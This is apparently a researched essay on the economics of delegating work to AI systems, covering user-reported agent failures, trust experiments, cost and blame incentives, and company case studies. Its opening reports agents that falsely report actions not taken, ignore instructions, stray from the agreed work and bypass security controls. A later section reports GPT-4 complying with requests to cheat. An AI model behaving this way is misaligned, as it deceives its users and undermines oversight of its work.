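An agent doing a long job makes many choices its user never sees. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for reports of failures in delegated work. They sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 kinds. The most common were running on without making progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed or expected course of work (11.5%) and reporting actions the agent had not taken (10.3%).

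These percentages are shares of complaints, not failure rates, and most of the posts came from programmers. The researchers also left out cases where an agent wasn't able to do the task, so their list covers how agents behave while doing a job. That behavior also affects the cost of delegation. One user reported that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone, which raises c_a, the cost of using the system, even if the final result is correct. An agent that falsely reports success raises L, the loss from an error, because nobody starts repairing the damage.

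The researchers then showed written examples to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five kinds of failure. Users tended to expect the more serious kinds to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds). They rated bypassing security controls the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, and only 5 of the 17 people who rated it said they had experienced it. Some of the others may have experienced it without knowing.

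People are also poor at remembering failures. Before seeing any examples, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure of this sort, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it. A manager who asks staff what goes wrong with the agent will probably get an incomplete list, and would learn more by showing them examples of failures.

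Users who had experienced a particular kind of failure rated it as less serious than users who had not, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to limit the damage, or they may have become used to the failures, as the engineers Vaughan studied became used to damage in the space shuttle's seals. Mittal and colleagues also recruited frequent users. Anyone who had lost a database and given up on agents was unlikely to take part, so the sample makes people who have experienced failures look less worried by them than they are.

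### When people delegate too little

Long before chatbots, researchers worried that people used algorithms too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people lost more confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes than in a human who made mistakes at the same task, even when the algorithm performed better. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Logg and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's on several prediction tasks, which they called "algorithm appreciation".

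The two findings are compatible. Fügener and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's experiments show a stronger reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's, not a general dislike of algorithms. Someone may trust an algorithm more than a person at first but lose that trust faster after seeing errors.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that neither aversion to AI nor appreciation of it is a general rule. People underuse good systems in some settings and overuse bad ones in others. The survey is selective and gives most experiments only a sentence or two, so it is better evidence that both errors occur than of how common each is.

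People tend to delegate too little when they have to give up control before seeing an answer. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel in which people underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were clearly better than they were. Apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore partly be a wish to decide for oneself. People also delegate less when they are confident in their own ability or responsible for the result. Allen and Choudhury found that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for what might happen if they accepted bad advice. This caution can be sensible for the worker even if it costs the employer money.

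People are more likely to trust an AI too much when its answer is already on the screen, sounds confident, and matches what they were inclined to think. They are also more likely to do so when nobody finds out afterwards whether the answer was right. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Irlenbusch cites work by Chevrier and colleagues in which people followed bad advice more often when it came from an algorithm, and earned less as a result. In a forecasting experiment by Jung and Seiter, time pressure made people less sure of their own forecasts and so more likely to rely on an algorithm, though Shaw and Nave found no clear effect of this kind.

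A person can refuse to let a system decide and then accept nearly everything it suggests. For example, a claims handler who approves letters without reading them might well have objected to sending them automatically. An organization that keeps a human decision-maker because its staff are wary of automation may therefore end up delegating the decision anyway.

It is also unclear how closely people's reliance on a system follows its accuracy. Irlenbusch reports that Diecidue and colleagues found people can fail to distinguish adequately between different chances that a machine's prediction is right. This is a serious problem for anyone applying a break-even rate, because error rates of 1% and 5% might both seem "very accurate" even though they fall on opposite sides of the limit for the $5,000 task.

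### Managers who decide for an organization

Most participants in these experiments decided about their own answers and earned their own rewards. The trivia teams decided as a group, but they still played for themselves. When a manager hands over a department's work, however, other people do the work and often suffer from the mistakes.

The evidence about managers comes mostly from hiring. Irlenbusch reports that Dargnies and colleagues found managers reluctant to leave hiring decisions to an algorithm that did better, because they overestimated their own skill at recruitment. Explaining how the algorithm weighed candidates' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it, but feedback on the managers' own errors led them to delegate more. This fits the metaknowledge explanation and suggests that such feedback can work in some settings after all.

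In a field experiment on teacher recruitment in Ghana, Awuah and colleagues found that full automation did better than giving human evaluators AI recommendations. The evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to grading in their own way. Kim and colleagues found that managers overrode an algorithm partly because of prior beliefs or conflicts of interest, which reduced the accuracy they gained from it. But in Wang and colleagues' study of loan decisions, people improved the results when they corrected bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case.

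These managers mostly delegated too little, but over-delegation may still be a concern in other settings. The managers were giving up or overriding decisions that they would otherwise have made themselves, so overconfidence made them hold on to the work. An executive who considers automating a support team has to estimate other people's error rate. Confidence in their own judgment won't keep the executive from over-delegating, and if they mostly hear about the team's mistakes, they may overestimate how often it makes them.

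If an executive believes that staff get 10% of cases wrong on the $5,000 task, when the true rate is 2%, a system with a 5% error rate will seem to save money. It would actually lose about $145 a case. None of the experiments described here tests whether executives make this mistake, or how often the prospect of saving money or avoiding blame affects their estimates of error rates.

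## How cost pressure changes the decision

A company that knows a system's error rate exactly may still over-delegate, because other people pay for most of the errors.

### The private break-even rate

Let s be the share of each loss that the organization itself bears. An error then costs the organization sL instead of L. Putting sL into the earlier formula gives a private break-even error rate of

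h + (c_h − c_a) / (sL).

In the $50 example, a company that bears the whole loss should accept an error rate of up to 12.8%. If it bears only a fifth (s = 0.2), an error costs it $10 and its private limit is 2% + 5.40/10, or 56%. Suppose it gives the work to a system that errs on 30% of cases:

| Average cost per case | Person, 2% errors | System, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the company | $6.20 | $3.60 |
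| Paid by customers and others | $0.80 | $12.00 |
| Total | $7.00 | $15.60 |

The company saves $2.60 a case and everyone else loses $11.20.

The same share matters much less when errors are expensive. On the $5,000 task, a company that bears a fifth of each loss has a private limit of about 2.5%, compared with 2.1% at full cost. It would have to escape 99% of the loss before its limit reached 12.8%. Passing losses on to others therefore distorts decisions about small, frequent errors the most, as long as the company bears the same share of a system's errors as of a person's. (It may not, which matters a great deal when people assign blame.)

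### Savings now and losses later

A manager may bear an even smaller share of the loss than the company does. Suppose the company bears the full $50 per error, but half of the losses arrive after it has paid the manager's annual bonus. A manager who cares only about the bonus counts $25 per error and sets the limit at 23.6%. If the company bears only a fifth of the loss and the manager counts half of that, the limit rises to 110%, so the manager would gain even from a system that got every case wrong.

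Ordinary discounting of future costs has a much smaller effect. At 10% a year, a $50 loss a year from now is worth about $45 today, which raises the limit only from 12.8% to 13.9%. The problem is losses that fall outside the period used to judge someone's performance.

Suppose a department handles 1,000 of these cases a month and gives them all to a system that errs on 20%, and complaints about the errors arrive four months later. At the end of the first quarter, the accounts show a saving of $16,200. But the system has made 540 more errors than the staff would have made, at a cost of $27,000, so the department is $10,800 worse off. By the time the complaints arrive, the manager may already have used the first quarter's figures to justify giving the system more work.

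In a 2026 Fortune article, researchers describe managers who cut jobs to show a quick return on AI spending, some before they had invested anything. The researchers studied millions of job-satisfaction reviews, along with financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They call the cuts self-defeating because layoffs make employees more hostile to AI, and employees' attitudes toward AI are among the strongest predictors of productivity at firms that use it. The causation could partly run the other way, since people probably like AI more where it works well. If the researchers are right, though, a manager who counts only the saved salaries is overlooking lost productivity.

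### Job cuts made in expectation

Many companies say they have reduced staffing because of what they expect AI to do. The Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) summarizes a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries by Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan. Nearly 90% of the organizations had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected productivity gains from AI, but only 2% had made large job cuts tied to AI they had put to use.

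The "thirty times" in the title exaggerates the gap. The underlying report, quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, compares the 2% with the 60% of organizations that made cuts in anticipation of AI. The 60% appears to include planned cuts and cuts of any size, while the 2% covers only large ones. The institute also sells advice on measuring the value of AI, so it has an interest in showing that companies act before they measure.

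Other surveys give very different numbers for job cuts. Angelo (2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, in which 80% reported workforce reductions. The reductions did not correlate with higher returns. But McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* finds that only 14% of respondents in 2026 reported job reductions due to AI over the previous year, although 32% of respondents a year earlier had expected them. Two-thirds reported little or no AI-related change in total employment.

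The surveys asked different people different questions, and a company can cut one department in anticipation of AI without changing its total headcount much. McKinsey's 14% is probably the better guide to how many companies have shrunk because of AI. Its respondents don't seem to have adjusted their expectations much after the shortfall, since 39% expect reductions over the next year. According to CIO Dive, Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI has also noticed that expected cuts tend to exceed real ones.

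Executives have some reason to be cautious about what AI will deliver. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of respondents said AI had contributed at all to their organization's operating earnings, about the same as a year before. The cost of running AI had begun to limit its use at about one in five organizations. Returns may still come later, so these figures don't prove that the early cuts were mistakes.

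A hiring freeze is easier to defend than a layoff. If a company isn't sure whether an AI system will be able to do a job next year, leaving a vacancy open for a few months costs little and is easy to reverse.

A layoff also changes the alternatives to the system. Suppose a company dismisses its staff because it expects a system to err on 5% of the $50 cases, and the system actually errs on 20%. If the staff were still there, the company could give the work back to them and pay $7.00 a case instead of $10.60. Without them, it may have to hire contractors at $15 a case, or $16.00 including their errors. That raises the break-even error rate to 30.8%, so keeping the system is now cheaper, and a manager who compares only the remaining options will conclude that the system is doing fine.

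Some layoffs that companies attribute to AI have little to do with it. In a December 2025 Resume.org survey, cited by the human-resources site People Managing People, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasize AI when announcing layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to financial constraints. Counts based on company announcements will therefore overstate how many jobs AI has replaced, and executives may give the same explanation in surveys.

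Whether a layoff involved delegation to an AI system depends on what happened to the work. If the company closed a product line or divided the tasks among the remaining employees, it delegated nothing to an AI system. But employees who inherit a colleague's cases without extra time may, within weeks, start approving an AI system's drafts without reading them. The layoff has then led to delegation that nobody decided on, even though AI did not cause the layoff.

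### Targets for AI use

Some companies set targets for how much their staff use AI. These targets reward staff for delegating tasks to AI whether or not the system is good enough to do them.

In an earlier example, a system erred on 1% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones, and one case in ten was unusual. On the $50 task, delegating the 900 routine cases in every thousand saves $5,310. Delegating the 100 unusual cases as well loses $860 of that, if people would get only 2% of them wrong. A target of delegating 90% of cases does no harm here, but a target of 100% forces staff to delegate the unusual cases, which they should keep. The company still saves $4,450 overall, so it can't see the mistake from its total savings.

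Executives are under pressure too. Allwork.Space reports a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which 73% of chief executives said their company's AI strategy was causing stress or anxiety, and 61% of executives believed they could lose their jobs over how they lead on AI. Writer benefits if executives see AI as urgent, so the exact numbers deserve some doubt. But an executive who fears dismissal for moving slowly and expects no personal penalty for a few thousand refunds that an AI system gets wrong has a reason to delegate too much to AI.

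Irlenbusch describes experimental work by Greiner and colleagues in which people followed an algorithm's advice more when their pay depended on their performance, or on beating others in a tournament, than when their pay was fixed. The extra reliance may have been sensible, since people with money at stake have more reason to take good advice, so the result doesn't show that competition makes people rely on algorithms too much.

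### Taxes on labor and equipment

Taxes can make a worker look more expensive relative to a machine than the worker is to society. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the United States taxes labor much more heavily than capital and so gets too much automation. In an MIT summary of their work, Brown gives average tax rates of 25% for labor over recent decades and 5% for equipment, software and buildings in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the effective tax on labor above 28.5%.

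Suppose tax makes up a quarter of the $6 that a person costs per case and a twentieth of the $0.60 that the system costs. The tax goes to the government and uses up no labor or electricity. Without it, the person costs $4.50 and the system $0.57, and the break-even rate on the $50 task is 9.9%. Taxes raise that rate to 12.8% for the company. They therefore distort the decision, but far less than bearing only a fifth of the losses does.

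Acemoglu and his coauthors, writing about systems that work reliably, argue that the last tasks a firm automates add little to productivity but still displace workers. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this ignores the other productive work people can do once a machine takes over a task such as running a checkout. The objection is stronger when displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

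The 2025 tax act again lets businesses deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, after the allowance had fallen to 40%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). This strengthens the incentive to buy equipment, but a company that pays for AI by subscription can normally deduct the fee at once anyway, just as it deducts wages. The act helps such a company mainly if its vendor saves money on data centers and lowers its prices. Payroll taxes, which apply to employees but not to software, probably matter more for most decisions about delegating work to AI.

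### When buyers can't see quality

Rivals can push even a careful company to over-delegate. In the example with a 30% error rate, a company that switches to the system can cut its price by up to $2.60 without earning less. Its customers lose an extra $11.20 a case, so customers who knew this would stay with a rival that used people. If they can't tell the two services apart, they will choose the cheaper one, and the rival must either lose business or switch too.

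Vendors can exploit the same ignorance when they sell AI systems to companies. Economists call this a market for "lemons", slang for bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad will pay only what an average one is worth. If that price doesn't cover the cost of making good products, their sellers leave the market, the average gets worse, and the price falls again.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people behave in such a market. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would get about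 55% right.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right. The software then replaced all ten systems, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, much as a product can do well on a public test but badly on a customer's own cases.

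| Poor systems out of ten | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer from a random system | 67.5% | 45% | 22.5% |
| Chance of a right answer from a random high-scoring system | 80.6% | 65% | 33.8% |
| Delegated decisions that went to a poor system, names only | 32.1% | 56.6% | 92.2% |
| Delegated decisions that went to a poor system, scores shown | 5.5% | 34.6% | 84.5% |

Participants delegated less when more of the systems were poor, but they did not adjust enough. Across the groups with and without scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They still delegated a third of their decisions in the worst market, where they would have done much better on their own than with even a high-scoring system. In the best market, they kept 40% of their decisions, although a randomly chosen system would have been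 more likely to get them right. Their estimates of how many systems were poor did not improve much with experience.

Showing people the scores did not change how often they delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. As a result, they got about 1.2 more right answers out of ten when three systems were poor and 0.8 more when six were. They showed no clear gain when nine were poor.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people use the scores less well as poor systems become more common. Most of the decline seems to occur because high scores become a less reliable guide to quality. A random pick from the high-scoring systems would be a poor one 12.5%, 33.3% and 75% of the time in the three markets, so participants did about as well as the scores allowed until nine systems were poor.

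The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it doesn't test whether good vendors would leave the market. The participants also couldn't try a system for months and keep it if it worked, as a company can. They were more like customers who contact a support line once a year and don't know what is answering.

### Who takes the blame

An organization also bears less of the loss if someone else gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver in a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and of those who built or chose it.

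One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where part of a reactor core melted. A valve had jammed open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room did not directly display the water level in a key tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. News reports blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that set off the accident but had kept the reactor running.

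Elish doesn't deny that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that public blame stopped with them, although designers and managers had created the conditions for those mistakes. The argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it can't show how often this happens.

A company that keeps a human reviewer may, intentionally or not, make that person responsible for errors they don't have time to catch. For example, a claims handler who approves four hundred letters in an afternoon can't check them carefully, but the handler's name is on every letter.

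People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes a case from Poland, based on a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. Advisers didn't have to explain decisions that followed the algorithm, but each override attracted attention from higher up, so some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

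Experiments suggest that people treat a machine's failure more leniently. Irlenbusch reports that Feier and colleagues found participants punished a bad result less when the decision-maker had delegated to a machine, but not when they had delegated to a person. In a study by Hüholt and Szech, people delegated moral choices with real consequences for charity more often to an AI than to another human.

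If this holds for companies, they will bear a smaller share of the loss from a system's errors than from an employee's. Call the shares s_a and s_h. The private limit becomes

(s_h / s_a)·h + (c_h − c_a) / (s_a L).

On the $5,000 task, a company that bears a fifth of every loss will accept a system error rate of up to about 2.5%. If it bears the full loss when an employee errs but only a fifth when the system does, it will accept up to about 10.5%, roughly five times its staff's error rate, even though the savings are tiny. Unequal blame can therefore cause over-delegation on the high-stakes tasks where equal sharing of losses makes little difference.

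Blame can also discourage people from relying on AI, as it did with the experienced workers who were wary of an algorithm's advice. Its effect on a decision depends on who would have to explain a failure.

### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also want to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them the number they reported for each roll, in cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how this second group gave the machine instructions.

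| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction makes cheating easier because people never have to ask for it explicitly. For example, someone can turn a dial toward profit without telling the machine to lie.

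The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest. Random choices would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, which is close to what they found. But chance can't explain the whole result, because the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. If they had chosen at random, only about one in six of them would have done so.

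The evidence that people delegate *in order to* cheat is weaker. In a second experiment, where delegation was optional, about half of the participants delegated, regardless of which type of instruction they could use. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment by Hamman and colleagues, in which people tended to choose human agents who gave the least away. As the paper's title indicates, delegating to a machine can also make people behave better.

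GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, compared with 42% for people, even though people earned a bonus for obeying. Newer models may refuse more often. Explicitly banning cheating on the specific task reduced compliance the most.

A die-roll game worth at most 60 cents is very different from a company's decision about customer service, but setting the dial resembles telling a department to halve its cost per case without saying how. The executive who gives that order never has to decide how many customers should receive wrong answers. Replacing employees with software also removes the chance that one of them will object or leave when a manager pressures them to turn down valid claims.

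### A loss returned to the deployer

Courts can make a company bear losses it has passed on to customers, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. The same answer linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,640.36, and Air Canada refused the discount.

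Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded a total of C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

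For this one error, the airline paid about 125% of the customer's loss. It had earlier offered a C$200 coupon, which would have covered 31%. But most people don't bring a claim over a few hundred dollars. If one in ten wronged customers claimed and won the same amount, the airline would pay about 12.5% of their total losses. About 80% would have to claim for it to pay the full amount. Bad publicity may cost a large airline much more than the damages.

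The ruling's legal weight is modest. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling also doesn't show that Air Canada had over-delegated, because the tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked or how often it was wrong. A chatbot that misleads one customer in ten thousand could still be well worth having.

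### When cheap, imperfect service is worth having

A cheap service with some errors is often better than an expensive one. On the $50 task, delegation saves enough to compensate everyone who loses by it as long as the error rate is no higher than 12.8%. With a 5% error rate and s = 0.2, the company saves $5.10 a case and its customers lose an extra $1.20, so a $2 price cut would leave both better off. With a 20% error rate, the company saves $3.60 and its customers lose an extra $7.20, so it can't afford a price cut large enough to make up for the errors.

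The case for an imperfect system can be stronger when the alternative is no service at all, such as a support line that would otherwise close at night. Let V be the value of a right answer. The system is then worth running while

e < (V − c_a) / (V + L).

If a right answer is worth $10 and the system costs $0.60, the limit on its error rate is about 63% when a wrong answer costs $5 and about 16% when it costs $50. When a wrong answer costs $5,000, the limit is 0.19%, compared with 2.1% when the system replaces a person. The limit is much stricter here because closing the line causes no errors, while a person's errors would also have cost money. "Better than nothing" is therefore a poor defense of an unreliable system that gives advice on matters such as medicine or law.

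Customers also need to know roughly how reliable the service is and be free to refuse it. Even then, they may refuse too often. Erlei and colleagues gave 30 people full information in the market with nine poor systems, so they could always identify the one that was right 90% of the time. The participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Some may have preferred to decide for themselves, but others were probably too cautious.

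Many people who are harmed by an AI system's errors have no such choice. The Polish job seekers got no discount for accepting an algorithm's assessment, and they couldn't switch to another employment service.

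## Companies that handed work to AI and took it back

When a company takes work back from an AI system, its executives usually have to explain why. Their explanations are some of the best public evidence of how decisions to delegate go wrong, although executives have reputations to protect and headlines often exaggerate the reversal.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had hired 350 veteran engineers, known inside Ford as "gray beards", after its automated quality systems fell short. Many outlets took this to mean that Ford had replaced engineers with software and regretted it. Tom's Guide titled its article *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and Bradley (2026) writes in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford "fired many of its engineers in favor of using AI".

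According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding in its design requirements. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. In their published remarks, neither said Ford had dismissed engineers to make room for AI.

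Experienced engineers left Ford, and TechSpot reports that much of their knowledge, often undocumented, was never included in the data that trained Ford's AI tools. Poon was vague about why they left, according to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026). Ford has cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, but other Detroit carmakers also cut office jobs, so AI may not be the reason. Many of the 350 engineers were former employees, but not all were returning to Ford. The company says it added them "through internal promotions or new talent", in a statement reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*.

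The dates don't fit a simple replacement story either. Ford hired the engineers over three years, so it must have started around the middle of 2023. Its two best-known AI inspection systems, which use cameras to spot wrong or badly fitted parts on the assembly line, came later, in January and December 2024, according to MENA TECH. Ford still uses AI cameras, and *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that one system now runs in 33 plants and alerts an operator when, for example, a hose is badly connected. The veterans have a different job, which is to hold weekly design reviews to find flaws before a blueprint reaches the factory, and to reprogram AI tools. The title of the OECD entry *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) attributes the recalls to AI failures, but the entry's assessment of one of the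 news reports finds no sign that the camera systems malfunctioned or caused harm.

Rogelberg puts the cost of Ford's recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. It is unknown how much of that came from relying on automated systems. TechSpot reports that executives also blamed the company's quality problems on teams that worked in isolation, and the pandemic had disrupted supplies.

It is just as hard to say what fixed the problems. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a 2026 survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. But Ford (2026) also credits a 2023 reorganization, replacing about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, and earlier work with suppliers. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, thanks to better software, and JD Power (2026), which runs the survey, found that quality had improved across the industry. Ford also responded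 to the disappointment by using more AI as well as more engineers, adding more than 100,000 automated AI tests of its software.

The best-supported explanation is that Ford misjudged what the tools could do. Poon's admission describes a false belief about what they could do with written requirements alone. Experienced engineers may have contributed to that belief by catching flaws that the requirements missed, which made the requirements look more complete than they were. Cost pressure is plausible given the job cuts, but the executives didn't mention it. Nothing they said suggests that success on a smaller task had persuaded Ford to rely on the tools.

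### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, reversed itself much faster. In June 2025 it introduced an AI "voice bot" that asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist (iTnews, *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*). In late July the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro, it argued that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

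Staff told their union that this was untrue. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, about three weeks after announcing the cuts, the bank withdrew them and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

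Even on the bank's own figures, the case for the cuts looks weak. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the contact center takes about 50,000 calls a day, so 2,000 fewer a week is a drop of less than 1%, which an ordinary busy month could offset. If the bank's roughly 2,400 contact center staff shared the calls equally, 2,000 calls a week would be the work of fewer than 20 people, not 45. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different dates and the bot may also have shortened the calls that staff still answered.

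The bank probably misjudged how many calls would still need a person, not the bot's error rate. The dispute was over that number, and even a bot that sorts every call correctly leaves the difficult ones for staff to answer. So the bank forecast its demand for staff badly, but it isn't clear that it gave the bot work beyond its competence. The union called the cuts "a cynical cost-cutting exercise". They would have saved money, but so would many other cuts, and the public record doesn't show whether managers believed their figures or failed to look hard at convenient ones.

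After the reversal, Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years and helped train a chatbot, said at its annual meeting in October that some of the jobs on offer were not the ones people had lost. The chairman replied, "We made a mistake", as Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) reports.

The bank kept automating, and the automation has lasted so far. By July 2026, a new system built with Microsoft was handling more than two million conversations a month. According to Tarre, a chatbot answers simple questions, regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow a fixed procedure, and customers whose language suggests vulnerability go to a person, along with a summary of the conversation so far. In May 2026, 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations ended without leaving the messaging channel. The bank calls these "resolved", but the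 figure isn't an accuracy rate, since a customer who believes a wrong answer may also leave satisfied. Still, the bank kept people for cases where L, the loss from an error, is likely to be high, and could do so partly because it still had the staff.

### Klarna's small retreat

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, became a standard example of AI replacing workers, and later of a company regretting it. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. It had stopped hiring for more than a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He said customers should always be able to reach a person.

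Klarna's retreat was small. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, reports that the company was testing a new kind of remote customer service job with two people. Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outsourcing companies, so they were not mainly meant to replace the AI. Klarna also expected its own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year as people left. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents.

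Klarna kept the assistant, and the assistant's workload grew. According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said on an earnings call that by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. That may be true of its hiring freeze and public claims, but Klarna has not taken back most of the work it gave the assistant.

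Klarna is the clearest of these cases of cost pressure, because its chief executive named it. His remark fits the second route to over-delegation, in which a company does not count some of the losses from poor service. According to The Information, Klarna's stock market filing reported that the assistant saved $39 million in 2024. Klarna had 93 million customers, so an average loss of just 42 cents per customer from worse service would have canceled the savings.

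No published figures show how often the assistant was wrong or how much quality fell. Klarna outsourced more of its human support during the same period, so Siemiatkowski's complaint about cost could apply to that as much as to AI. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it reasons to advertise its savings and reassure customers.

### From estimating house prices to buying houses

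Zillow is the case closest to the Peter Principle. The American property website had published automatic estimates of house values, called Zestimates, since 2006. They were popular, and a wrong one did little harm because an owner or buyer could ignore it. In 2018 Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought houses to renovate and resell. In early 2021 it began using the Zestimate as its opening cash offer for some houses.

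To buy houses profitably, Zillow had to predict what each one would sell for several months later, not just estimate its current value. It made money only if the difference between the purchase and sale prices more than covered repairs, fees and the cost of holding the house. An error that hardly mattered in an estimate on its website could turn a profit into a loss.

Sellers also made the task harder, because they were more likely to accept offers that were too high. Suppose Zillow's offers are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers above that, Zillow overpays by an average of about 4% for the houses it buys, or $12,000 on a $300,000 house. The same selection effect makes a promoted worker's record look too good. The real effect was probably smaller, because many owners don't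 know what their house is worth and Zillow inspected houses before completing a purchase.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then reduced the value of its unsold houses by $304 million and announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

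This account is consistent with both a good record on a smaller task and misjudged ability on a larger one. Competition may also have contributed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that managers had raised offers to catch up with Opendoor, a rival. If so, people caused part of the overpayment, and perfect estimates of house values would not have prevented that part. The pandemic had also made house prices unusually hard to predict, so a model that was good enough in 2019 might have failed in 2021 anyway.

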